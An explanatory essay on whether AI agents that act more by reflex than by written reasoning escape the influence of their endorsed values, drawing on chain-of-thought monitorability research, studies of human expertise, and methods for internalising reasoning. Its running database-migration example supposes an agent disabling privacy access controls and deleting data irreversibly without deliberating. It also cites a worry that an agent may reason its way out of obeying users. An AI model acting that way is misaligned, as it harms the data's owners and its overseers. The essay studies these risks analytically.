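# The objection that growing single-pass competence makes explicit deliberation unnecessary for AI agents

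## The objection and the claim it answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. An AI agent combines such a model with software that can run commands, read files or send messages. It can work at a task for hours, repeatedly acting and checking the result. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. Some writers on AI safety have inferred from this that if an agent has to reason in words to get through a long task, the values it affirms when it thinks about them can influence what it does.

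The objection is that explicit reasoning may be a passing stage. A new driver thinks about every junction, but a year later can drive the same route while thinking about something else. If models develop similarly, they will do in a single pass what they used to do by reasoning, and the values that influenced their work through that reasoning may stop influencing it.

### Tokens, passes and turns

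A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It produces each token in one run of the network, called a forward pass. The numbers that represent the text so far pass through a fixed stack of layers, and the next token comes out. The text with this token added is the input to the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, trace the importance of written reasoning to this loop. A result from the late layers of one pass can reach the early layers of a later pass only if the model writes it down.

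A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use "System 1" for a model going straight from input to response and "System 2" for any method that generates intermediate tokens first, labels they take from the psychology of fast and slow thinking. A model's single-pass competence is what it can get right without intermediate tokens. The name is slightly loose, since a command of thirty tokens takes thirty passes; it means that the model starts on the command straight away. Explicit deliberation is narrower than chain of thought. It means weighing options in writing before choosing one, so adding up a column of figures in a chain of thought is not deliberation in this sense.

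An agent's work divides into turns. In the notation of Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, an agent works on a task *q* over *T* turns. At turn *t* it has a context *x*ₜ, which holds the task and everything the agent has so far written, done and observed. It may write some reasoning *r*ₜ, it takes an action *a*ₜ, and it receives an observation *o*ₜ. If π is the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to its possible next outputs, there are two ways to act:

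- with fresh reasoning: *r*ₜ ~ π(· | *x*ₜ), then *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *x*ₜ, *r*ₜ)
- without it: *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *x*ₜ)

An action of the second sort is a reflexive action. The context *x*ₜ still contains any reasoning from earlier turns, so a reflexive action at turn 90 can use something the agent worked out at turn 3.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database from an ageing system to a new one, and the job takes 200 turns. In the first few, the agent looks over the old tables and writes a plan. Most of the rest are routine and much alike, such as copying a batch of records, running a check or fixing a date format. A few are different. At turn 60 the agent finds 4,000 customer records that fit no field in the new system, and it can drop them, squeeze them into a notes column, or stop and ask. At turn 140 the quickest way to clear a fault is to switch off the controls on who may read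 customers' private details. At turn 195 it is time to delete the old copy, a step that is unlike any other in the job and that the agent can't undo.

### The claim about long tasks

No single author seems to have set out the whole claim. Put together from several, it runs as follows.

1. Long tasks need planning.
2. Planning of that kind needs written reasoning.
3. An agent's endorsed values, the ones it affirms when it reflects on them, enter its actions through that reasoning.

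Therefore, on long tasks, the values that shape what the agent does will tend to be the values it endorses.

A common argument for planning, which Seth Herd discusses in the essay *System 2 Alignment* (2025), is that the chance of error compounds over many steps. An agent that has a 90% chance of getting each of five subtasks right will get all five right only about 60% of the time. Over the 200 turns of the database job, an agent that is 99% reliable per turn has about a 13% chance of making no errors. One response is to make every step more reliable. Herd thinks this misdescribes how people manage long projects, since people make mistakes all the time and succeed by noticing them and going back. Someone or something therefore has to keep track of the plan and check whether it is still working. So "planning" here has to include supervising one's own work as well as listing the steps at the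 start.

The link from planning to writing comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. They argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, must use its chain of thought as working memory, because a single pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. Designing a migration plan for hundreds of linked tables may well be "sufficiently difficult" in this sense, but the decision at turn 195 may not be, since it is important but doesn't obviously require many steps.

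The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) give an early version of the third step in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. The agents they discuss keep files of ordinary sentences that serve as beliefs, desires and plans. A program feeds those sentences to a language model, which writes a plan that determines what the agent does. In one simulated town, an agent with the goal of running for local office spent its day canvassing the neighbours. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents are much easier to align (to build so that they don't seek power in ways their makers would reject) because people can write the goal in plain English and read the resulting plan.

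Their account supplies a mechanism but little reflection, since the agent is mostly given its goals. Herd's work adds the reflection. *System 2 Alignment* describes agents that have "habits" of thought and action from training alongside the explicit goals in their instructions. It proposes using deliberation and review before important actions to hold the agents to those goals. A later essay, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), describes an agent that finishes a subgoal, asks itself why it was doing that, and works its way up to the user's request. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the breadth of human ability.) The agent may eventually ask why it follows the user's requests at all. Herd describes this as a shift from habitual to goal-directed cognition and finds it worrying, since nobody can predict what the agent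 will conclude, and an agent that behaved well out of habit might decide to behave differently.

So the claim is about which values govern an agent, and it leaves open whether those values are good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are reassured by roughly the same mechanism that alarms Herd. Neither side quite asserts that endorsed values will come to guide long tasks, but that conclusion is a reconstruction from what they do assert.

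In the 2023 agents, an outside program made the model write a plan every simulated day, whether or not the model needed one. The agents that Cheng and colleagues train decide each turn whether to write any reasoning. The objection is strongest against these newer agents.

### The premises of the objection

The objection, too, exists mostly in pieces. A reasonably complete version needs four premises:

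1. Skills that once needed written reasoning become reflexive as models grow and train.
2. Agents deliberate only where deliberating pays.
3. The decisions for which it still pays become a smaller and smaller part of what agents do.
4. Endorsed values reach an agent's actions only through explicit deliberation.

The first three together imply that deliberation shrinks. Add the fourth, and the influence of endorsed values shrinks with it.

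Premise 1 has the most support in print, though usually with a limit attached. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) describes how people come to solve some problems intuitively after enough practice at reasoning through them, but adds that complex arithmetic never becomes intuitive. Yu and colleagues tried to reproduce this process by training a model to give directly the answers it used to reach through intermediate tokens. They compare this to a driver learning a route, and they also report that it doesn't work for some tasks. The essayist Gwern made a broader claim in a January 2025 comment, reproduced in Willison (2025), that much of the point of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was to produce training data for its successors. On this view, every problem o1 solved by a long search could yield a clean transcript "to train a more refined intuition". If that is right, turning reasoning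 into intuition is a routine part of making the next model. Even Korbak and colleagues, whose case rests on models needing to reason in writing, accept that fewer tasks will require it as models manage more complex reasoning inside the network.

One could test this premise by switching off written reasoning in successive models and measuring how hard a problem each can still solve. It would also matter whether a skill that a model has internalised through practice carries over to kinds of problem it hasn't practised, and whether there are some kinds it would remain unable to solve without written reasoning, however much training it gets.

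The second premise starts from the computation that deliberation requires. Paglieri and colleagues (2025) argue that planning before every action uses a lot of computation and makes agents worse at long tasks, that never planning also limits their performance, and that agents should therefore learn when to plan. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, pose the same choice for agents that learn by trial and error. These agents can follow a reactive policy, which maps each observation directly to an action but may do badly in situations unlike its training, or they can plan at the moment of decision. Both papers propose ways to build agents and give developers a reason to ration deliberation, but they don't show that agents ration it well. The word "only" in the premise is a reconstruction. The relevant evidence would be records of when agents reason if left to choose, along with experiments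 that delete the reasoning at a given turn, or add some where the agent wrote none, and check whether the action changes.

Premise 3 is also a reconstruction, and it is easy to miss. Without it the conclusion doesn't follow, because deliberation might move to other problems. Yu and colleagues expected this, because a system that has made its old skills automatic can spend its reasoning on problems it can't yet do well. A company whose agent moved one database this year may next year give it forty to move, plus the redesign of the billing system. The total amount of reasoning could rise even though no step of the original job needs any. How much successive models deliberate on the hardest work people actually give them would therefore be better evidence than results on fixed tests.

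The last premise is the third step of the claim with "only" added. None of the authors above uses it in an objection. A defender of the claim can reject the premise by saying that training also builds endorsed values into reflexes. But if those values guide choices without deliberation, the argument no longer needs long tasks or written reasoning. Researchers could test the premise by asking a model what it values, then comparing its choices with reasoning switched on and off. If both sets of choices fit the stated values equally well, the premise is false.

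### Unnecessary, unprofitable, absent

It is tempting to slide from "the model doesn't need to reason here" to "the model won't". The two are separate, and there is a third possibility between them. Let *U* stand for how well things turn out and *c* for the cost of writing the reasoning. The value of computation at a turn is then

*V* = E[*U* | reason first] − E[*U* | act directly] − *c*

where E means the expected value. Reasoning is **unnecessary** when acting directly does just as well, so that the first two terms cancel. It is **unprofitable** when *V* is zero or less. It is **absent** when the agent writes none.

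If reasoning costs five cents and raises the chance of a correct action from 98% to 99%, whether it is profitable depends on the cost of a mistake. For a batch copy that costs a dollar to redo, the improvement is worth one cent, so the reasoning is useful but unprofitable. For the deletion at turn 195, where a mistake might cost a million dollars, the same improvement is worth $10,000. Unnecessary reasoning is unprofitable if it costs anything, but plenty of unprofitable reasoning would still have helped a little.

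Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do it. A model may well write reasoning it doesn't need, but failing to reason when it should seems more worrying. After 194 smooth turns, the agent might delete the old copy without reasoning first, even though reasoning would have been very valuable at that point.

Who sets *U* complicates this. If training rewards finished migrations and ignores privacy, reasoning about the access controls at turn 140 earns no reward, and an agent trained to economise on reasoning may learn to skip it. Yet that reasoning might have been well worth doing by the values the agent itself endorses.

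### How much the objection would establish

Depending on how far one pushes the premises, the conclusion comes in different strengths.

The weak version of the objection is that most turns need no fresh reasoning. Cheng and colleagues state that plans and judgements from earlier turns go on supporting later actions, and that the agent needs new reasoning only when the situation has changed too much for the old reasoning to be sufficient. This does little to weaken the claim. An agent that reasons at 12 of its 200 turns deliberates at no more than 6% of them, but those 12 could include turns 60, 140 and 195. During the routine copying in between, the agent is also carrying out a plan it made deliberately, so the values that shaped the plan still affect what it does at turn 90.

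On the middle version, whole tasks need no written reasoning. An agent that has trained on thousands of similar migrations might do this one entirely by reflex. The nearest thing to a source is *LAWS* (2026), which proposes a system that stores and reuses neural network computations. It borrows a view of human experts as relying overwhelmingly on fast recognition. Applying that view to a 200-turn agent is a reconstruction. If this version of the objection is right, the claim holds only for unfamiliar tasks. On familiar ones, the agent acts on whatever values training has built into its reflexes.

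The strong version of the objection is that no decision that matters needs written reasoning, however new the situation. No one cited here defends it. *LAWS* keeps deliberation for genuinely novel cases and for cases where the intuitive response sets off a conflict. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to need reasoning, which is compatible with some always needing it. But the objection needs something close to the strong version to refute the claim outright, because the claim can still hold if only a few decisions need deliberation, as long as those are the ones where values make a difference. The agent would have to decide what to do with the 4,000 records as immediately as it copied table 31, and as well as if it had thought the matter through.

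## How human skills become intuitive, and what experts still reason about

People reach this standard at some things. A fire officer with twenty years' experience can walk into a burning house and see what to do, while a recruit would have to work it out. Much of the objection's plausibility comes from cases like this. But psychologists and philosophers disagree about what practice changes inside the learner, and some of their accounts fit a neural network much better than others.

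### What practice changes

The simplest accounts of skill learning divide it into stages. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) traces these accounts back to Bryan and Harter, who reported in 1899 that telegraph operators learned to produce letters automatically, then words, then whole phrases. Paul Fitts and Michael Posner made this into a general theory in 1967. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do, often talking themselves through it. In the associative stage, they link situations to responses and make fewer errors. In the autonomous stage, the skill runs with little attention. The theory describes how the need for conscious control declines as people learn, but it doesn't explain what they have acquired that makes the control unnecessary.

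In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters did far better than novices when the position came from a real game, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Masters see familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, where novices see separate pieces, so their advantage isn't simply better memory. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites Chase and Simon's estimate that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. On this account, practice stores patterns in long-term memory, and recognising one brings a promising move to mind. Simon later called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", though he thought that experts also search ahead from the moves that come to mind this way.

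Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed how memory comes to replace calculation with practice. A child first works out 4 + 3 by counting, and each time stores the problem and its answer as a separate memory, or instance. When 4 + 3 comes up again, the child starts counting and retrieving all the stored instances at the same time, and whichever process finishes first supplies the answer. The more instances there are, the sooner the fastest retrieval tends to finish, so memory increasingly supplies the answer even if counting gets no faster.

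Some arithmetic shows what this does to speed. Suppose that one stored instance takes two seconds to retrieve on average, and that the times follow an exponential distribution. The quickest of *N* independent instances then takes 2/*N* seconds on average, which is one second with two instances and a tenth of a second with twenty. The early repetitions save a lot of time and the later ones very little. Logan proves that a broad class of distributions gives the same general shape:

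*RT* = *a* + *bN*^(−*c*)

Here *RT* is the response time after *N* practice trials, *a* is the part that practice cannot remove (such as the time to press a key), *b* is the part that practice can remove, and *c* is the rate of learning. The same curve fits almost every skill that psychologists have timed, including cigar rolling. In Logan's simulations of the race, calculation still finished first 21% of the time after 16 exposures to a problem and 16% of the time after 32.

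If people learn answers in this way, practice on some problems should do little for others. Logan describes an experiment on "alphabet arithmetic", with problems such as A + 2 = C. After twelve sessions on one half of the alphabet, people added large numbers about as quickly as small ones, so they had evidently stopped counting. When they switched to the other half in the thirteenth session, they slowed down sharply. Each extra step along the alphabet again added about 400 milliseconds, so they had learned a set of answers without becoming much better at counting.

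A rival view is that practice builds general if–then rules, though even rules can be narrow. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) cite an experiment with the programming language LISP in which some people practised working out what code would produce and others practised writing code to produce a given result. Both groups were much more fluent at the task they had practised, although a later study found some transfer to the other.

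Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician, described five stages of learning a skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice driver follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner starts to notice things the rules leave out, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and plans around it. A proficient driver sees at once what matters but still has to decide what to do about it, while an expert also sees at once what to do. On this account, learning changes perception, so that the learner stops relying on rules and grasps the situation as a whole. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intuition in chess* that this differs from Simon's view because the Dreyfuses deny that experts assemble the whole from smaller parts.

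Gary Klein's account comes from studying the commanders of firefighting crews. Klein and two colleagues found that commanders under pressure usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare just two. The commanders recognised the type of situation, which suggested an action, and then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it wouldn't, they changed it or moved on to the next most plausible idea. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making. The learner gains a stock of situations with their typical signs and remedies, much like Chase and Simon's patterns. But imagining the action is a deliberate step, so even in this account, which is about as favourable to intuition as any, experts check what comes to mind when they have the chance.

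### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which professionals' intuitions went wrong, and Klein on cases in which they went right. In a joint article, they tried to work out when each happens, and agreed on two conditions for intuitions to go right. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what will happen or what will work, and the person has to have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

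Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since any public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price. Misleading feedback can be worse than none, as in a story Kahneman and Klein retell about an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself and his hunches kept coming true.

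The same person can meet the conditions for skilled intuition in one part of a job but not in another. An auditor may be very good with unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that such uneven skill is normal, and that experts often can't tell where their skill ends. A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. For example, many people who hear that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. About half of students at leading American universities get this wrong, though checking the answer takes a few seconds.

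Experts are better at noticing when a situation is unusual, such as when a set of symptoms fits no familiar disease. Kahneman and Klein count this as part of real expertise, but it helps only when the situation looks odd. In the database job, an expert might well notice that 4,000 records fit no field, but might not question a deletion command that resembles hundreds of harmless earlier ones.

Even when experts stop to think, they sometimes choose a familiar idea over a better one. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* reports on positions in which a well-known move was tempting but inferior. Eight experts and eight novices chose it. Two of those experts wrongly believed that it gave checkmate, and the other six thought it improved their position.

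### Whether experts gain from thinking longer

If expertise is mostly intuition, having more or less time to think should make little difference to how well experts perform. Chess is convenient for testing this because computers can grade the moves and the Elo system rates every player. Beginners are rated below 1000 and grandmasters usually above 2500.

Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave stronger chess players (mean rating 2194) and weaker ones (mean rating 1836) five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud. Vidulich and Tsang report that in both groups the final moves were better than the first moves mentioned, especially in hard positions. The stronger players kept their first idea in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of hard ones, compared with 50% and 25% for the weaker players. So the experts' first ideas were often good enough in easy positions, but in hard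 ones they changed their minds about as often as the weaker players did.

Chassy and colleagues object that the first move a player mentions doesn't come purely from intuition, since players in this kind of experiment typically spend a couple of minutes studying the position before proposing a move. That seems right, but it may strengthen Moxley's conclusion, because if some thought had already gone into the first moves, the comparison would understate the benefit of thinking.

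Several studies of fast chess suggest the opposite. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared three masters with three weaker players in slow games and in blitz games, which allow about five minutes a side. Only the weaker players' moves got worse in blitz. But six players is a very small sample, and a chess expert's ratings of the moves didn't distinguish the two groups even in the slow games, which the masters should have won almost every time. A measure that crude could easily miss a decline. Gobet and Simon (1996) looked at Garry Kasparov's results when he played several masters at once and so had much less time per move. His performance rating fell from 2750 to 2646, which they considered a small drop. The philosopher Barbara Montero considers it a large one, and other critics calculated that it would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to around sixtieth.

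Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used much more data. In samples of blitz tournaments, players' blitz rankings accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their rankings by ordinary rating, and Burns concluded that differences in skill come largely from fast processes. That may be true, but it is a claim about differences between players, and thinking longer could still help all of them. If extra time improved everyone's moves by the same amount, the fast and slow rankings would match perfectly.

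The study by Chassy and colleagues has a similar limit. They showed 63 strong players, eight of them rated above 2700, a series of positions for five seconds each and asked them to judge on a seven-point scale who stood better. Rating accounted for 44% of the variation in players' errors, which is impressive for such a short look. World-class players were off by 1.17 points on average and the weakest group by 1.58. But nobody had longer to look, so the experiment can't show how much more thought would have helped. Chassy and colleagues also say that looking ahead remains important in chess.

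The best direct test compares the same experts with and without much time to think. Vidulich and Tsang compared the moves of 20 grandmasters who had played one another in both slow and blitz games in Wijk aan Zee, Netherlands, in 1998 and 1999. The slow games allowed about three minutes a move and the blitz games 7.5 seconds. A chess program measured how far each move fell short of the best one, in units worth roughly a pawn. The average loss per move nearly doubled in blitz, from 0.20 to 0.38, and 18 of the 20 players got worse, so even grandmasters' intuition doesn't replace everything that thinking contributes.

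Their second study covered eleven world championship matches, in which players could divide their time as they liked but had to complete 40 moves in 150 minutes. Moves that took under a minute were generally more accurate than slower ones, presumably because the champions moved quickly when the position was easy. Just before the deadline, the quick moves were less accurate than the slower ones. Quick moves also produced the fewest blunders, but those blunders were rather large. Vidulich and Tsang caution that a fast move isn't necessarily intuitive. A player can think while the opponent's clock is running, so a move that looks instant may rest on several minutes of thought. An agent's reflexive actions can likewise rest on a plan it made earlier.

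Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined how players ration their thinking time, using more than 12 million games. For each position, they estimated how much a chess program's deep search would improve on the move it found with almost no search. Players spent longer on positions where the improvement was larger, and this relationship was stronger among better players. This supports the objection's second premise for people, who tend to deliberate where it helps more. It also suggests that improving at chess includes getting better at judging when to stop and think.

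Outside chess the results are mixed. *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making* (2010) found that experienced doctors diagnosed complex cases better after thinking about them consciously. In *When should I trust my gut?* (2012), Dane and colleagues had people judge basketball and tell genuine designer handbags from fakes, and found that intuition did better relative to analysis as expertise rose. They had picked tasks that are hard to break into parts, which may explain the difference, since a doctor can work through a hard diagnosis step by step but perhaps can't judge a handbag that way. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) offers a little support for this from chess. Short-term tactics usually require calculating exact sequences of moves, and less skilled players had more trouble with them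 than with long-term strategy, particularly when short of time.

### Thought within skilled action

Hubert Dreyfus drew a stronger conclusion from the five stages, which he and his brother also applied to ethics. He argued that expert action at its best involves no deliberation, and that thinking about what one is doing tends to spoil it. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who became unable to make simple throws to first base when he had time to think about them. In another, the Dreyfuses had the international master Julio Kaplan play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. But his opponent also had only five seconds a move, so the result shows only that Kaplan could play good fast chess without much conscious thought. He might still have played better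 with an hour to think.

Montero, a former ballet dancer, replies that experts often think about what they are doing while performing well. She criticises the experiments that seem to show otherwise. In some of them, footballers dribbled worse when researchers asked them to report which part of the foot had just touched the ball. But a skilled footballer wouldn't normally attend to that, and thinking about where the defender is heading may affect their dribbling quite differently.

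Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain (2016) propose a view they call meshed control, in which automatic processes handle the details of an action, freeing attention for the wider situation and for adjusting those processes. A driver on a familiar road in fog doesn't think about the pedals, but may well think about how fast to go. On this view, practice shifts thought from the details to the wider situation. Ivy (2023), in *Unconscious Intelligence in the Skilled Control of Expert Action*, takes a position between the two sides, arguing that automatic actions can themselves be intelligent, so an action done without conscious thought isn't necessarily a mindless habit.

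Some of this dispute is about emphasis. Dreyfus accepted that experts deliberate when they have time and a lot is at stake, though he described this as reflecting on their intuitions rather than calculating. Where the two sides do differ, the chess evidence mostly goes against him. Chassy and colleagues reasoned that if experts grasped a position whole, its complexity shouldn't affect their judgement, but the average error rose from 1.31 points in simple positions to 1.50 in complex ones. Dreyfus is more convincing about throwing a ball, where there is no time to deliberate. An agent on a long task can nearly always pause between turns, so its situation is more like the chess player's than Knoblauch's.

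Surgery is perhaps the closest human parallel to a 200-turn task. Moulton and colleagues found that experienced surgeons chatted or listened to music during routine stretches of an operation. When they reached a difficult part or found something unexpected, they slowed down or stopped, and some turned the music off or asked the team to be quiet. Training can also encourage planning. Fire commanders tend to act without forming an explicit plan, but Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015) found that after training that stressed goals, consequences and risks, they more often made a plan before acting and still responded to unexpected events as quickly as before.

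### How far the analogy reaches

Recognition is the part of the analogy that carries over best. Training adjusts a network's weights over a vast number of examples, and afterwards the network can respond to a familiar kind of input straight away. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), for example, measures how well a network plays chess when it picks every move without search. A network doesn't have to store separate instances in the way Logan describes, but in both cases work done during practice saves work later.

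If single-pass competence in AI agents resembles human skill, the narrowness of human skill weakens the objection. People who had practised a task with one half of the alphabet until they no longer needed to count had to count again when given the other half. Reingold and Sheridan found that chess experts lost much of their speed advantage when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual symbols for the pieces. An agent that has learned to do database migrations without deliberating might similarly struggle with an old system that has strange conventions. It might also generalise better than people do, and only experiments on networks can settle that.

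Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to networks as well, but a developer can do more to meet the second. When Captain Sullenberger landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, he had never practised a water landing, because the airline's simulators couldn't reproduce one. Developers can train a model on thousands of simulated disasters, and every copy then has that experience. This supports the objection, since some decisions that are rare in a human career needn't be rare in training. Good feedback is harder to arrange. If the score depends on whether the migration finished, and nobody checks a year later whether a deleted record mattered, the model learns under conditions rather like those of the typhoid doctor.

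Other features of human skill don't carry over to language models. In Logan's race, calculation runs alongside memory and takes over whenever memory is slow, so a person who has half forgotten an answer falls back on working it out. A standard language model has no such fallback within a single pass. It does the same amount of computing whether the input is familiar or strange, and always produces a next token. To fall back on calculation, it has to start writing, and training must teach it when to do so, much as a surgeon knows when to slow down.

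One common explanation for why people automate skills is that working memory is limited, so they can consciously attend to only a few things at once. An agent can keep its whole plan in its context, so it has less need to free up attention. Logan rejects this explanation and argues that novices lack knowledge rather than attention, which fits neural networks better. But networks still differ from people in their main constraint, which is the number of steps a single pass can perform in sequence. Remembering many answers gets around that limit only for problems close to the remembered ones.

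Agents also don't get tired by turn 195 or find checking an effort. Kahneman and Klein note that people often fail to check an intuition because checking is hard work or because they don't bother. An agent may still skip the check if its training has penalised long reasoning, but a developer can change that penalty far more easily than anyone can change how tiring people find it to concentrate.

The last difference is when the learning happens. A person who moved 150 tables by hand would be quicker and surer by the end, and Logan observed the beginnings of automatic performance within a single session. Most deployed agents work with fixed weights. They can copy the pattern of their earlier turns or consult notes they made along the way, but only while that text is in their context. Their lasting automatisation happens in training, before the job begins. If the job involves a kind of decision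 that training didn't cover, experience on that job won't build the skill into the weights.

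## How training turns written reasoning into immediate answers

Developers can build a skill into a language model's weights by training the model on the answers its own reasoning produced, gradually deleting the written steps, or rewarding it for succeeding with fewer tokens. Game-playing programs went through a similar process earlier, which researchers have measured much better.

### Training on the final answers

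In System 2 distillation, Yu and colleagues train a model on its own answers. The model, Llama-2-70B-chat, first answers each question several times, writing intermediate text each time. If most of the attempts agree, the researchers keep the majority answer and discard the intermediate text. Otherwise, they drop the question. They then train the same model to give the kept answer immediately. The method doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, because it uses agreement between attempts as a substitute for correctness.

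One test asked for the last letters of some words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The model got 30% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it rephrased the question first. After distillation, it got 98% right when answering directly. This is so much better than the rephrasing method that the model must have gained something besides that method's reasoning. The filter accounts for some of the improvement, since accuracy was 87.5% without it. But the model could probably already pick out letters and mainly needed to learn what the question was asking for.

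A result on judging supports the objection better. The model had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The slow method listed criteria, scored each reply on them and averaged the scores, which took five or six times as much computation as a direct verdict. The distilled model wrote only four tokens, and its verdicts agreed with people's more often than the slow method's did. Weighing several considerations before reaching a verdict looks a good deal like deliberation, and here training made it immediate.

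The method failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, partly because only 57% of the training answers were correct. Yu and colleagues also think that these problems need a different kind of reasoning. In a typical problem, the second step uses the result of the first, and the model being trained can infer little about either step from the final number.

### Taking the steps away gradually

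Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got much further with arithmetic by starting from the written steps and removing them slowly. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) To learn 12 × 34, a model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. The researchers then delete the first token of the working and train the model to produce the rest without it. They go on deleting until only the question and the answer are left. If *x* is the question, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the tokens of working and *y* is the answer, training minimises

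−log *P*(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*)

while *s*, the number of deleted tokens, rises from 0 to *m*.

Their main model was GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and is tiny by current standards. It needed 246 tokens of written steps to multiply two nine-digit numbers. When the researchers trained it without any written steps, it got none of these problems right. When they instead removed the steps gradually during training, it got 99% right without writing any, and it was 11 times as fast as the version that wrote them all out. GPT-4, a far larger model, got none right even with written steps. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a network to imitate the internal states of a model that wrote its steps. With GPT-2 Small, that method got only 10% right on five-digit numbers.

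The new method had limits too. With eleven-digit numbers, the same network couldn't do without all of its working, although it kept over 70% accuracy at four times the speed when the researchers removed part of it. The results on GSM8K were mixed:

| Model | No steps, ordinary training | No steps, after gradual removal | With written steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
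| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Phi-3 gained the most from written steps and internalised the smallest share of that gain. Four models on one test are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that better reasoners internalise their reasoning more easily.

Training was also slow and unstable. Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass through the training data, and training failed when they tried sixteen on seven-digit numbers. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication were identical except for their random seed, but only one learned the task. At eight tokens per pass, removing a 10,000-token plan would take 1,250 passes. Multiplication also follows the same procedure for any digits, whereas a plan for moving a database depends on its contents.

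Later work has looked at why gradual removal succeeds where ordinary training fails. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analyzed a network trained this way and found that it had learned to combine digits that are far apart in the problem, which ordinary training doesn't encourage. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. With the digits laid out in a grid, a network with 321 parameters is enough to learn multiplication.

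*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds a proof for one simple task, parity. Given a list of +1s and −1s, the network has to find the product of *k* particular entries. The written steps multiply these entries in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Training removes the steps over log₂ *k* stages (eight stages when *k* is 256), after which the network answers in a single pass. All this supports the objection's first premise, because a model's failure to answer directly may come from its training and not only from the limits of a single pass.

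Other recent methods compress the steps instead of removing them. In the approach that *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) analyses, a single latent token replaces the text of each step. A latent token is a list of numbers with no word attached, and in some versions the model computes it and then takes it back in as input. *CIRF* (2026) uses a short series of reusable tokens, with more tokens for harder problems, and warns that using too few can hurt performance. When a model generates such tokens one after another, it still runs extra passes before it answers, so its reasoning is shorter but not immediate.

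### Paying for shorter reasoning

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to choose which steps to delete. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Developers who want shorter reasoning can charge for length:

*R* = *S* − *λL*

Here *R* is the reward, *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *L* is the number of reasoning tokens, and *λ* is the penalty for each token.

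Suppose a model is right 95% of the time with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 90% of the time with 200. If a correct answer scores 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.0001, the long attempts score 0.75 on average and the short ones 0.88, so training favours the short ones. With a tenth of that penalty, the long attempts score 0.93 and the short ones about 0.90, so training favours the long ones. How much the model ends up reasoning therefore depends heavily on the penalty the developer picks.

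A model trained like this may write less because it has internalised some steps. It may also have cut redundant steps, which *Sep-Latent* (2026) points out are common in chains of thought. Or it may be making more mistakes because the reward for writing less outweighs the penalty for them. Token counts can't separate these explanations. A better check is to test the model without written reasoning before and after training. If its score doesn't improve, it has only learned to write less.

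Searchformer, a 2024 system that Deng and colleagues describe, shortened its reasoning in a related way. Its developers trained a network to write out the steps of a search algorithm, then trained it further on shorter searches picked from its own attempts. It then needed fewer steps than its original examples contained, but it still had to search.

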